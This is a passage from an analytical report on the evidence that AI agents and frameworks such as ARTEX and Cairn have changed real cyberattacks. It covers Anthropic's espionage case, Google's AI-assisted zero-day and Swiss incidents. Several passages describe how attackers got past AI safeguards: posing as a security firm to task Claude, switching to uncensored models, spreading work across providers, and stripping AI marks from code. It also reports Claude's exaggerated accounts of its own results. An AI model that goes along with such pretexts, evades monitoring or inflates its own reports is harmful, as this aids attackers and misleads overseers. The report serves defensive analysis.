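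Even a full conversation may not show whether an attacker used what the model produced. In another case, the researchers could confirm that a model had drafted a series of manipulative marketing e-mails, but not that anyone had sent them. They found no conversations from the probable French speaker, who was collecting passwords and access keys from vulnerable servers. They did have the tools, the results and a settings file with 121 types of command that the agent could run without asking permission. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers in the study mostly used closed models. That may not hold for attackers in general, since the study covers only people careless enough to expose their files.

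An exposed server can connect AI use to a crime more firmly than a prompt history alone. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security firm SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups. The servers held AI messages alongside stolen credentials and 46 builds of file-encrypting software. An investigator would still have to match the times of particular messages with particular break-ins to learn what the AI contributed.

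When malware calls an AI model, the evidence is in its code. PROMPTSPY, Android malware that the security firm ESET discovered, contains a fixed prompt for Google's Gemini model. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini chooses where to tap or swipe. Google Threat Intelligence Group could therefore see exactly what the developers used AI to do. The code doesn't show how many phones PROMPTSPY infected, and Google found no apps containing it in its official store.

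Speed, as seen by the victim, is the weakest evidence, because ordinary scripts could send thousands of requests a second long before language models existed. It can still add to a case built from several clues. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Volexity as writing that "no single data point can provide conclusive evidence" that attackers used a language model. Volexity nonetheless had high confidence that a group it calls UTA0388 had used one, because of the campaign's pace, its variety and some nonsensical decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* gives examples, including invented institutions, single e-mails that mixed English, Mandarin and German, and malware packaged with Buddhist chants.

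In this case a provider could check the inference. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banned ChatGPT accounts that overlapped with UTA0388 and were used for phishing and scripting. The e-mail address used to register one of the accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages. This is about as good as AI attribution gets, because it combines Volexity's evidence from the attacks with OpenAI's evidence from the model's users.

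### Did AI find the zero-day of May 2026?

No such check exists for an exploit that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026. It was the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The exploit, a Python script, got around two-factor authentication, the extra login step after a password, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google reported the flaw to the vendor and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

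Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find and weaponise the flaw. It based this on the script itself, since it didn't think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini. The script had many comments explaining the code as a teacher would, an invented severity score, and textbook-like formatting, with detailed help menus and tidy code for coloured text.

These marks are good evidence that AI wrote the script. Criminals have little reason to write tutorials inside their own tools, and making up a severity score is a typical language-model mistake. But a person who found the flaw by hand could have asked a model to write the exploit or tidy up a rough version, and the script would look the same.

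Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that, before reading the script, an analyst gives the three explanations below chances of 20%, 30% and 50%. (The table leaves out the less likely case in which AI found the flaw and a person wrote the script.)

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of seeing the marks | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found the flaw and wrote the script | 20% | 80% | 39% |
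| A person found the flaw and AI wrote the script | 30% | 80% | 59% |
| A person did both | 50% | 2% | 2% |

The last column comes from multiplying the two before it and dividing by their total:

P(AI found the flaw | marks) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.16 / 0.41 = 39%

The probability that AI wrote the script rises from 50% to 98%, which would justify high confidence. The probability that AI found the flaw also rises, but only because the marks nearly rule out a script written entirely by a person. If AI wrote the script, the probability that it also found the flaw is still 40%. An analyst who already assumed that criminals have AI write all their scripts would therefore learn nothing from the marks about whether AI found the flaw.

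Google makes a separate argument about the discovery. The flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, where the developer had written in an assumption that something could be trusted. The usual automated tools look for crashes and known dangerous patterns in code, so they tend to miss such flaws. A language model can infer what the developer intended and detect an exception that contradicts it.

This argument compares AI mainly with other software, but human reviewers also read code for its intent, and they were finding logic flaws long before language models could. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more common such flaws are among AI's discoveries than among people's. The 39% in the example rises to 66% if they are three times as common, but only to 49% if they are one and a half times as common. Google gives no figure for this ratio and accepts that models still struggle with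 the complicated permission rules in business software.

The published evidence strongly supports AI's role in writing the exploit but only moderately supports its role in finding the flaw. Google's wording allows for this, because a model that explained a few lines of code to a human researcher would also have "supported" the discovery. Retellings are less precise. OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026), another AI-written entry, describes the criminals as trying to use AI to discover the flaw "autonomously" and treats the teaching-style comments as confirmation.

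A log showing that the model pointed out the flaw before the user did would be almost conclusive evidence that AI discovered it. Without such a log, researchers could give the unpatched code to models available in early 2026 and count how often they found the flaw without a hint. Frequent success would make it more plausible that AI discovered the flaw, but it couldn't show what happened in this case.

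### The espionage campaign of November 2025

The best-known case based on provider logs is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation misusing Claude Code, and spent the next ten days working out its extent and banning accounts. The attackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

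The attackers had built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and, at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, decided when to start exploiting a flaw, when to use stolen credentials and what data to take.

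Anthropic concluded from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests that AI had carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. At the peak, the attackers' activity produced thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person typing. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its online summary and corrected this the next day.) Far more data went into Claude than came out as text, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

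This is strong evidence that the attackers had automated their use of Claude, but the percentage is much less certain because Anthropic doesn't say what it is a percentage of. It can't simply be a percentage of time. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was between about 1% and 14%, mostly below the 10–20% that Anthropic gives for the campaign as a whole.

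The percentage also leaves out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said this was the hardest part and took a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. If people spent 200 hours on the framework, and each target then took 100 hours of work, 85 of them by AI, AI's share of all the work would be 28% for one target and 80% for 30. A high figure can therefore reflect how often the attackers reused their framework as well as how independent the model was.

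Logs are also a poor record of what succeeded. Claude's summaries were often exaggerated, listing credentials that didn't work and "discoveries" that were public information. Investigators therefore also needed evidence from the victims to establish what had actually been stolen.

### What the critics wanted to see

Security researchers complained mainly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces other organisations need to check whether they were victims of the same attack. These could include the attackers' tools or the computers they attacked from (Murray, 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*). Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, told his followers that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products could already detect the techniques it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared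 indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements.

The complaint was fair from the standpoint of defence, and it matters for actor attribution, since other investigators could have compared the indicators with those of known groups. But indicators would have been little help in settling the argument about AI's role, because an attacking computer has the same address whether a model or a person is controlling it. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked for more relevant evidence: prompts, code samples, and details of where the model failed and how often people had to step in. She also pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks AI had actually accelerated and which could have been done just as well with ordinary tools. Klein's answer about private sharing doesn't address that. Anthropic has since changed its practice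 on indicators, and its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes them for several operations.

Other critics doubted that the AI could have done so much. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database, reports that outside researchers were much more measured than Anthropic about the campaign's importance. They had found that agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. That objection no longer held by April 2026, when Mythos Preview could sometimes finish one of AISI's ranges alone. The critics may still have been right about the weaker models of 2025, and the repeated human approvals in Anthropic's own account partly support them.

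The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how powerful its models look, though it has little to gain from telling customers that spies used them for weeks or months of work. Meta released open models, so LeCun wasn't neutral either. Neither side's motives help much in deciding what Claude did.

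The wide press coverage doesn't add much independent evidence either. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* collects dozens of articles about the campaign, but they mostly retell Anthropic's account, so treating each one as a separate confirmation would count the same source many times. A few are instead about Anthropic's efforts to measure political bias in Claude.

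Anthropic had "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups and that the targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and were inactive on a Chinese holiday. The working hours are weak evidence, since a private contractor could keep the same hours, and the overlaps can't be assessed without the details, some of which Klein said he couldn't share. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model, and suggested the attackers wanted to be seen.

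Whether AI did the step that mattered depends on what the group could have done without it. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. A state can hire ten people, and the attackers mostly used common open-source tools, so for a group like this the campaign looks like a large productivity gain. The same campaign by a small criminal gang would have been good evidence of diffusion.

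### Errors in both directions

Investigators can miss AI use. An attacker can delete telltale comments before using a script, or ask the model not to write them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no provider log. Cisco Talos saw one attacker switch from a model that refused a task to an uncensored version that completed it. Attackers who stay with closed models can spread their work across several, so that each provider sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this as increasingly common. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found groups using software that pools many accounts behind one connection, which hides individual users' patterns.

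The opposite mistake is to see AI where it made no difference. Ordinary programmers now use AI all the time, so an attacker who copies code from a public project may copy its AI-written comments too. Some people also write neat, well-explained code without any help.

These errors make trends in AI attribution hard to read. Suppose AI writes 60 of 100 attack scripts one year, and 70% of those scripts carry visible marks of AI use, as do 5% of the scripts people write. Analysts would flag 44 scripts as AI-written. If AI writes 90 of 100 the next year, but attackers have learned to remove the marks and only 30% of the AI-written scripts still carry them, analysts would flag about 28. Apparent AI use would fall by more than a third while real use rose by half.

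AI also makes it harder to identify the attacker. Anthropic found criminals using stolen access keys to run attacks through other people's AI accounts, in one case for roughly three weeks, so the activity appeared under the rightful owner's name. Anyone can download agent frameworks that automate most stages of an attack. Two unrelated groups using the same framework may leave similar traces, and an investigator could mistake them for one group.

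The most serious consequence for an early warning system is that attackers' skill becomes harder to judge. Investigators have long treated a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded group, often a state agency, but Anthropic now considers that clue unreliable. One group had found unknown flaws in a security product, and Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates. An investigator who saw only the exploits might have suspected an established state team. If such mistakes are common, the statistics will count newcomers using AI as experienced state hackers, and the spread of these capabilities could be well under way before the record shows any new kind of attacker.

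## What does the record of real attacks show?

Even if some individual attributions are wrong, a long list of cases could reveal a trend. Miessler's ledger, *AI Hacking Incidents*, contained 289 reported attacks by 17 November 2026:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported attacks | 5 | 27 | 80 | 177 |
| AI did attack work | 0 | 0 | 13 | 79 |
| AI only assisted a person | 5 | 27 | 67 | 98 |
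| Share in which AI did attack work | 0% | 0% | 16% | 45% |

The cases of attack work include 25 in which AI ran the attack on its own and 67 in which it ran semi-autonomously.

### Why reports can multiply when attacks don't

At the 2026 rate, the ledger would gain about 201 attacks in a full year, two and a half times as many as in 2025. But each entry comes from a published report, and the number of reports depends on who is looking and what they choose to publish. For example, all five entries for February 2024 come from one announcement by OpenAI and Microsoft about state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, and they make up almost a fifth of that year's total. Miessler introduced the ledger only in November 2026, so he may also have missed more of the older cases than the recent ones.

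The total also covers more than hacking. All five cases from 2023 and at least ten of the 27 from 2024 involve cloned voices or faces, mostly for fraud. Someone who tricks a company into a bank transfer with a fake video call doesn't need to break into its computers, so a rise in such scams would be weak evidence about software exploitation.

Of the 289 attacks, only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers, 201 have a report from just one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. A single publisher can be right, especially if it is an AI provider with private logs, but nobody else is in a position to notice if it has misjudged what the AI did.

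The changing mix of cases may be more informative than the total. If publishers had simply become keener to report AI attacks of every kind, both kinds of case would have grown by about the same factor. Instead, cases of AI assistance rose by less than half from 2025 to 2026, while cases of AI doing attack work rose sixfold. The change in the ratio between them is:

(79 / 98) / (13 / 67) = 0.806 / 0.194 ≈ 4.2

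Reporting alone could explain this only if attacks run by AI had become about four times as likely to reach the ledger, relative to attacks in which AI only assisted. Reporting has probably shifted somewhat in that direction, because a criminal asking a chatbot to improve an e-mail is no longer news, but a fourfold shift in one year would be large. The mix is therefore moderately good evidence that attackers are handing more of the work to AI, which points to at least a productivity gain.

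### What Anthropic found in 832 banned accounts

An AI provider can see how attackers use its models even if no victim reports an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only banned accounts for which investigators had enough detail about what the account had done.

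The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat posed by the user, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Because these are added, an account can score highly without any known victim, so a high score indicates worrying misuse but doesn't necessarily mean that an attack succeeded.

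Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% developed tools with it, mainly malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a victim's network. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated operations easier, but accept that better detection may have contributed. If Claude became more capable during the year, its contribution to the same request could also have earned a higher score, even if the attackers were no more ambitious. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, so the typical attacker's range of methods didn't widen.

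Guru and colleagues' boldest claim is that orchestration now distinguishes dangerous attackers better than technical skill does. Orchestration here means building a system in which AI links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. They found a correlation of only 0.28 between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. The researchers thought the system it had built around Claude Code set it apart.

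The evidence that skill is a poor guide is stronger than the evidence that orchestration is a good one. ATT&CK has no category for AI-run orchestration, so the researchers couldn't compare it across all 832 accounts, and the evidence for it comes largely from one campaign. The weak correlation with skill may not apply to attackers in general either, because the sample leaves out those who avoided Claude or escaped detection, who may be disproportionately skilled.

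Orchestration also required skill in 2025. Klein, one of the study's authors, described building the espionage group's framework as the hardest part of its operation. That changed in the summer of 2026, when attackers began using frameworks that anyone could download.

### ARTEX

On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report based on Mandiant's investigations, its own tracking of attackers and activity detected on Google's platforms. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published at the end of October, summarises the September report as showing that the most advanced adversaries are beginning to move from basic prompting to agents. CyberInsider reports that, in one case, a criminal used a multi-agent framework to build and launch, in under six hours, a large operation to steal passwords and access keys.

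ARTEX has since drawn more official attention than any other framework. It takes a goal in ordinary language and divides the work among several AI agents, which use whatever language model the operator connects. Its developer released it in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing. By August, attackers were using it against organisations around the world, according to the FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026).

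The alert describes intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. It also mentions an analysis of attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX, in which Chinese models were the most common. Cheap DeepSeek models were used most, partly because they did not visibly object to requests presented as security testing. American providers would therefore have no logs of much of this activity.

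The clearest harm was in South Korea, where criminals attacked financial institutions and took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The scale is much less certain in another case, where attackers used ARTEX in a compromise that affected customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. One version of the FBI alert says that this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream customers' systems. The version in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published on 19 November, refers instead to "attempted sign-ins". Attempted sign-ins may have failed, so it is safer to treat the figure as the number of systems targeted, not the number breached.

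The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a scan that found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and 24 November, 90% of them first seen after the withdrawal. Some of these panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the figure measures the tool's spread rather than the number of attackers using it.

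### Cairn and the medical imaging flaw

The best-documented case of AI finding a zero-day during an attack involves Cairn, another open-source framework. On 10 September, Amazon's investigators found a Cairn server that its operator had left open to the internet. They could read the operator's instructions and the agents' output, according to *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026).

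The operator had given the agents a list of addresses belonging to East Asian universities and told them to gain access. They spent about 16 hours and 148 actions on one line of attack, which failed. They then collected about 80 real usernames and tried more than 30,000 credential combinations over six hours, also without success. Finally they came across an open-source application for labelling medical images and found an unreported flaw in it. Zorz (2026) writes in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that the agents went from exploring the application to placing their own files on the server in about 11 minutes.

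The operator intervened in one session, giving the agents a route into a second university that ran the same software. Amazon believes the attacker had used the same flaw to get into that university. The application's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it. Someone could have known about the flaw and kept quiet, but that wouldn't change what the agents did. Their own output records the discovery, after an instruction that contained no hint of it, whereas in the May 2026 case Google had to infer from the style of a script that AI had helped find a flaw. Amazon is less sure who the operator was. IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) reports only moderate confidence in a link to China, based partly on the language of the instructions and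 the time zone.

These agents changed direction after their failures, unlike the lone agent in Yu and colleagues' trial. Still, the discovery came from one campaign, and Amazon learned of it only because the operator was careless. Nobody knows how many similar runs failed completely.

Cairn has other users. Greig reports that Google saw it in intrusions at US aerospace companies, and that Gambit Security found a criminal group using it against online retailers.

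### A system that read patches and attacked

The framework in Google's November report monitored popular web applications for security updates and found flaws to exploit by comparing the code before and after each update to work out what the developers had fixed (Faisal, 2026, *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*).

Investigators had found the software itself, so its purpose isn't in much doubt. But an automatically launched exploit may fail to break in, so the number of launches wouldn't measure the harm.

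Google also had a reason to present the finding dramatically. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a summary it published the same day, describes the threat and promotes the company's AI security products. That doesn't make the finding doubtful, but "era" overstates evidence that centres on one framework. The government warnings that followed are better support for the wider claim.

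### Switzerland's five cases

On 24 November, the Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* announced the country's first confirmed cases and said the agents had succeeded in every attack known to the agency. Two days later, the NCSC's director, Florian Schütz, said in an interview that four of five attacks had succeeded. Three of the five targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded, without major disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) notes that neither the announcement nor the interview explains the difference in figures.

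Four of the five attacks succeeded, but five cases are too few to give a precise success rate. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. They are far from random, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The published record could look the same if agents had attacked 100 Swiss organisations and broken into four.

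The attackers and tools in these cases are unknown. The Swiss agency named ARTEX and a similar framework, CyberStrikeAI, only as examples of available tools. It also said the number of such agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October.

Other governments report more attacks without giving comparable counts. The Hacker News quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as seeing "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September, some of which took internet-facing services offline. Italy's incident response team said that in cases it had observed directly, agents broke into many systems within a few hours. In the United States, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) refers to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’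 AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies attackers had breached this way.

### Which explanation fits each case?

The agencies largely agree on what has changed. CISA states that the frameworks let attackers attack more organisations, faster and by more routes, without changing their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports that the American, Swiss, Italian and German alerts similarly describe familiar attacks that move faster and reach further. The agencies may have shared information, but several describe incidents they handled or observed themselves, so their agreement is stronger evidence than repeated press coverage of one company's report.

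The agents' involvement is well established in most of these cases, which makes "no AI effect" a poor explanation for them individually, though it could still account for part of the rise in the ledger's total. The other three explanations fit as follows:

| Case | Best fit on current evidence | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX, South Korean finance | Diffusion or a productivity gain | The attackers' earlier record |
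| ARTEX, ConnectWise | Productivity gain | Evidence that the attackers reached systems they had failed to enter before |
| Cairn, East Asian universities | Productivity gain or diffusion | The operator's skill, or similar finds in heavily tested software |
| Google's patch-reading framework | Productivity gain or diffusion | Whether its operator could write such exploits by hand |
| The five Swiss attacks | Unclear | The attackers' identities and how well the victims were defended |

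The case for diffusion is strong in principle. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, and that small groups can run several campaigns at once "at a scale previously unavailable to them". Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reads Google's September findings similarly. CISA's view that techniques haven't changed is compatible with diffusion.

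A tool that a novice could use isn't proof that novices are using it successfully. Greig reports that Microsoft blamed the ConnectWise attack on Chinese state-backed hackers, who are unlikely to be novices. The low-skilled intruder who breached 14 companies by giving AI agents vague instructions is better evidence, because investigators could see how little that person contributed. More cases with that kind of detail would show whether successful use is widespread among novices.

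Of these cases, the Cairn discovery is the strongest evidence that AI can do more than speed up attacks. Agents found an unknown flaw and exploited it in a real attack, and no person chose the steps in between. This is a new form of automation, but it falls short of a novel offensive capability. The flaw was of a well-known type, and a specialised research application has probably had far less scrutiny than a browser or an operating system. A competent human tester examining the same function might also have found the flaw. The evidence for a novel capability would be much stronger if agents repeatedly found flaws in products that large security teams had already searched.

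The attacks may also be new in their scale. The FBI says that ARTEX is particularly good at exploiting neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, which get less security attention than a company's main products. If agents are making tailored break-ins profitable for the first time at thousands of organisations with such systems, that scale would be a new capability. Italy's account of many systems falling within hours is some evidence of this, but investigators would still need to show that the agents adapted to each victim and that criminals weren't already attacking similar victims.

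Ordinary defences also still work against the agents, at least some of the time. According to the FBI alert, security software blocked attempts to reach the servers that control a company's network. *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Schütz as saying that the agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. His agency advises installing critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours, which is difficult for organisations that typically take weeks.

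### Speed at the expense of stealth

These frameworks tend to gain speed by giving up stealth. The FBI calls ARTEX's traffic "forensically noisy", because the agents make large numbers of requests that may set off alarms. The noise matters less if the attack is over before anyone responds. Suppose an intrusion takes three hours and a company's security team takes five to investigate an alert and cut off access. The company will detect the attack and still lose its data. If the company can isolate affected machines automatically within ten minutes, the same noise gives the attacker away in time. In the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice dated 5 December, the bureau accordingly advises organisations to automate such responses. (The "super intelligence" of the title refers to tools built on language models.)

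This exchange should suit extortionists better than spies. A criminal who has copied the files has little to lose from discovery, whereas a spy may want to stay in a network for months. Yet state-linked groups appear among the users of both ARTEX and Cairn, so some evidently accept the risk of discovery. Losing access perhaps matters less to them when an agent can try again with little effort.

The attacks may not stay easy to spot. Italy's team warns that each of the agents' actions can look like normal traffic on its own, and that defenders have to judge the pattern as a whole. An operator could also slow the agents down, which would still save labour but remove one of the main clues that AI was involved.

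The record also overrepresents noisy attackers, because victims are most likely to notice those who make thousands of requests. Careful attackers who use AI quietly will be underrepresented, and they are probably the most skilled. A record dominated by fast, clumsy attacks on familiar weaknesses is therefore good evidence that such attacks are happening, but weaker evidence that more advanced attacks are not happening.

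### Has harm risen with activity?

Attacks run by agents have harmed real victims, but these cases don't establish that total losses from cyberattacks have risen along with the number of AI incidents. The best-documented losses are the personal data of about 67,000 people in South Korea and the service interruptions that Britain reported. The Swiss attacks caused no major disruption, and the FBI's December notice names no victims and gives no number of incidents, according to ThreatRoundup.

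Attributing incidents to AI because of their timing can overstate the harm it has done. The FBI issued its ARTEX alert on the day that the US aviation authority stopped flights nationwide for hours. A large Microsoft 365 outage had occurred the day before, and problems at major banks followed shortly after. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting the outages to ARTEX, and officials had identified technical faults behind several of them. Greig's article on CISA's warning lists recent incidents at the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, but nobody has shown that AI agents caused them.

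Breakout time is how long an attacker takes to spread to other systems after first getting in. OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026), an AI-written summary of CrowdStrike's annual report, gives an average of 29 minutes for 2025. A shorter breakout time leaves defenders less time to limit the damage, but it doesn't measure the damage. The figure predates ARTEX, so it can't show the new frameworks' effects.

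The same summary calls CrowdStrike's 89% increase a surge in "AI-enabled cyberattacks", but CSIS describes it as a rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI. Attacks by such adversaries can rise simply because more groups start using AI. Suppose ten groups each carry out ten attacks a year. If four of them use AI in the first year and eight in the second, attacks by AI-using groups double from 40 to 80, while the total stays at 100 and the victims may be no worse off.

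Even a real increase in attacks needn't produce an equal increase in losses:

total loss = attempts × success rate × average loss per success

If attackers make 1,000 attempts, 5% succeed and the average loss is $200,000, losses total $10 million. If agents make ten times as many attempts, but only 1% succeed and the victims are smaller firms that lose $100,000 on average, losses are still $10 million. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible for cheap, noisy attacks on neglected systems. If the success rate and average loss stayed at their original levels, losses would rise tenfold to $100 million just because attackers made more attempts. A sharp rise in losses would therefore show that the problem had become more serious, but not that attackers could do anything new.

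## Which data are missing, and who could supply them?

Much of the evidence that would distinguish a faster attacker from a new kind of attacker already exists, but the people who hold it don't publish it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that public disclosures cover only a fraction of real attacks, and that government agencies and large companies see far more than most researchers do. The evidence that is published often comes from interested parties. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' own analyses when they note the growing evidence of AI use in real attacks.

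The table ranks seven gaps by how much closing each one would help to tell a productivity gain from diffusion or a novel capability.

| Rank | Missing data | Who holds them | What they would help to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI providers' misuse logs, matched to break-ins | AI companies and victims' investigators | Whether the attacker could have managed without AI |
| 2 | Failed and undetected attacks | Security firms and victims, for the failures | Whether attackers succeed more often or only try more often |
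| 3 | Attackers' hours and costs before AI | Testing firms and police | Whether an attack used to be impossible or just expensive |
| 4 | Secret state operations | Intelligence agencies | Whether anyone had done it before |
| 5 | Unpublished capability tests | AI developers and government testers | When models first became able to do it |
| 6 | Use of open-weight and private models | Hosting companies, and whoever recovers an attacker's computer | How much AI use the providers' logs miss |
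| 7 | Dates of first exploitation | Investigators and operators of decoy machines | When attacks on a flaw began |

### Matching AI logs to break-ins

An AI provider's logs record what an attacker asked for, and the victim's investigators can see what worked. Combined, the logs and the investigators' findings would show how much the attacker understood, which steps AI carried out and whether those steps got the attacker in. An analyst could then distinguish a skilled group using AI to save time from a novice using it to do something previously out of reach. Twenty cases documented this well would be better evidence for making that distinction than thousands of entries in a catalogue of exploited flaws.

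Public matches between AI misuse and malicious activity are rare. One is the overlap between accounts OpenAI banned and Volexity's phishing investigation. Aguirre and colleagues at RAND recommend that AI developers and the analysts who track attackers build a widely accessible database of these correlations.

A database that links banned accounts to break-ins could easily fill with false matches. Suppose a provider has banned 1,000 accounts and investigators have records of 500 break-ins, which makes 500,000 possible pairs. If 40 of the pairs are genuine, and the matching rule wrongly links one unrelated pair in 10,000, the database will contain about 50 false matches and at most 40 real ones. A rule based only on dates and the victim's industry would produce many more false matches. A distinctive malicious file that appears in both records is far stronger evidence, so each entry should state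 what the match is based on.

Providers hesitate to share logs because they contain customers' conversations, and victims don't want to publicise what they lost. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would ease both worries by letting two organisations find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. A provider could compare the server addresses and file hashes from its banned accounts with those from an investigator's cases, and the two would need to discuss only the matches. Hashing the addresses before exchanging them would not be enough, because the older but still common IPv4 system has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and a computer can try them all.

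### Attacks that failed or went unnoticed

Suppose that attackers broke into 20 well-defended companies last year and 200 this year. The attempts that failed would show what had changed:

| | Serious attempts | Break-ins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| This year, if attackers only try more often | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% |
| This year, if attackers have become more capable | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

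A public list of break-ins omits failed attempts, so it would look the same whether attackers had made ten times as many attempts or their success rate had risen tenfold. More break-ins at a constant success rate would point to a productivity gain, while a tenfold rise in the success rate against equally good defences would point to diffusion or a novel capability.

Firms that sell security software see blocked attacks at thousands of customers, but they count them differently. One might count every blocked connection, while another might count a month-long campaign as a single attack. A useful count would include only serious attempts, such as running an exploit or using a stolen password, because automated scanning would otherwise dominate the total.

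Companies have little reason to publicise attacks that nearly worked. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, plans to accept voluntary reports of near misses, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) still listed this as a future feature in October. Voluntary reports would also come mostly from organisations with good security teams. A government could get a more representative picture by paying investigators to examine the records of 1,000 randomly chosen organisations. If 2% of them had suffered a break-in, the survey would estimate the national share to within about one percentage point.

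Nobody holds data on attacks that nobody noticed, but the overlap between separate investigations gives a way to estimate their number. Ecologists use the same method to count animals:

total ≈ (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both lists

If a security firm finds 60 break-ins, a government agency finds 50, and 15 are on both lists, the total is about 60 × 50 / 15 = 200. The two lists cover 95 different break-ins, so both organisations missed roughly 105. This assumes that a break-in on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, both organisations find noisy break-ins more easily than quiet ones, so the true total would probably be higher.

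### What attacks used to cost

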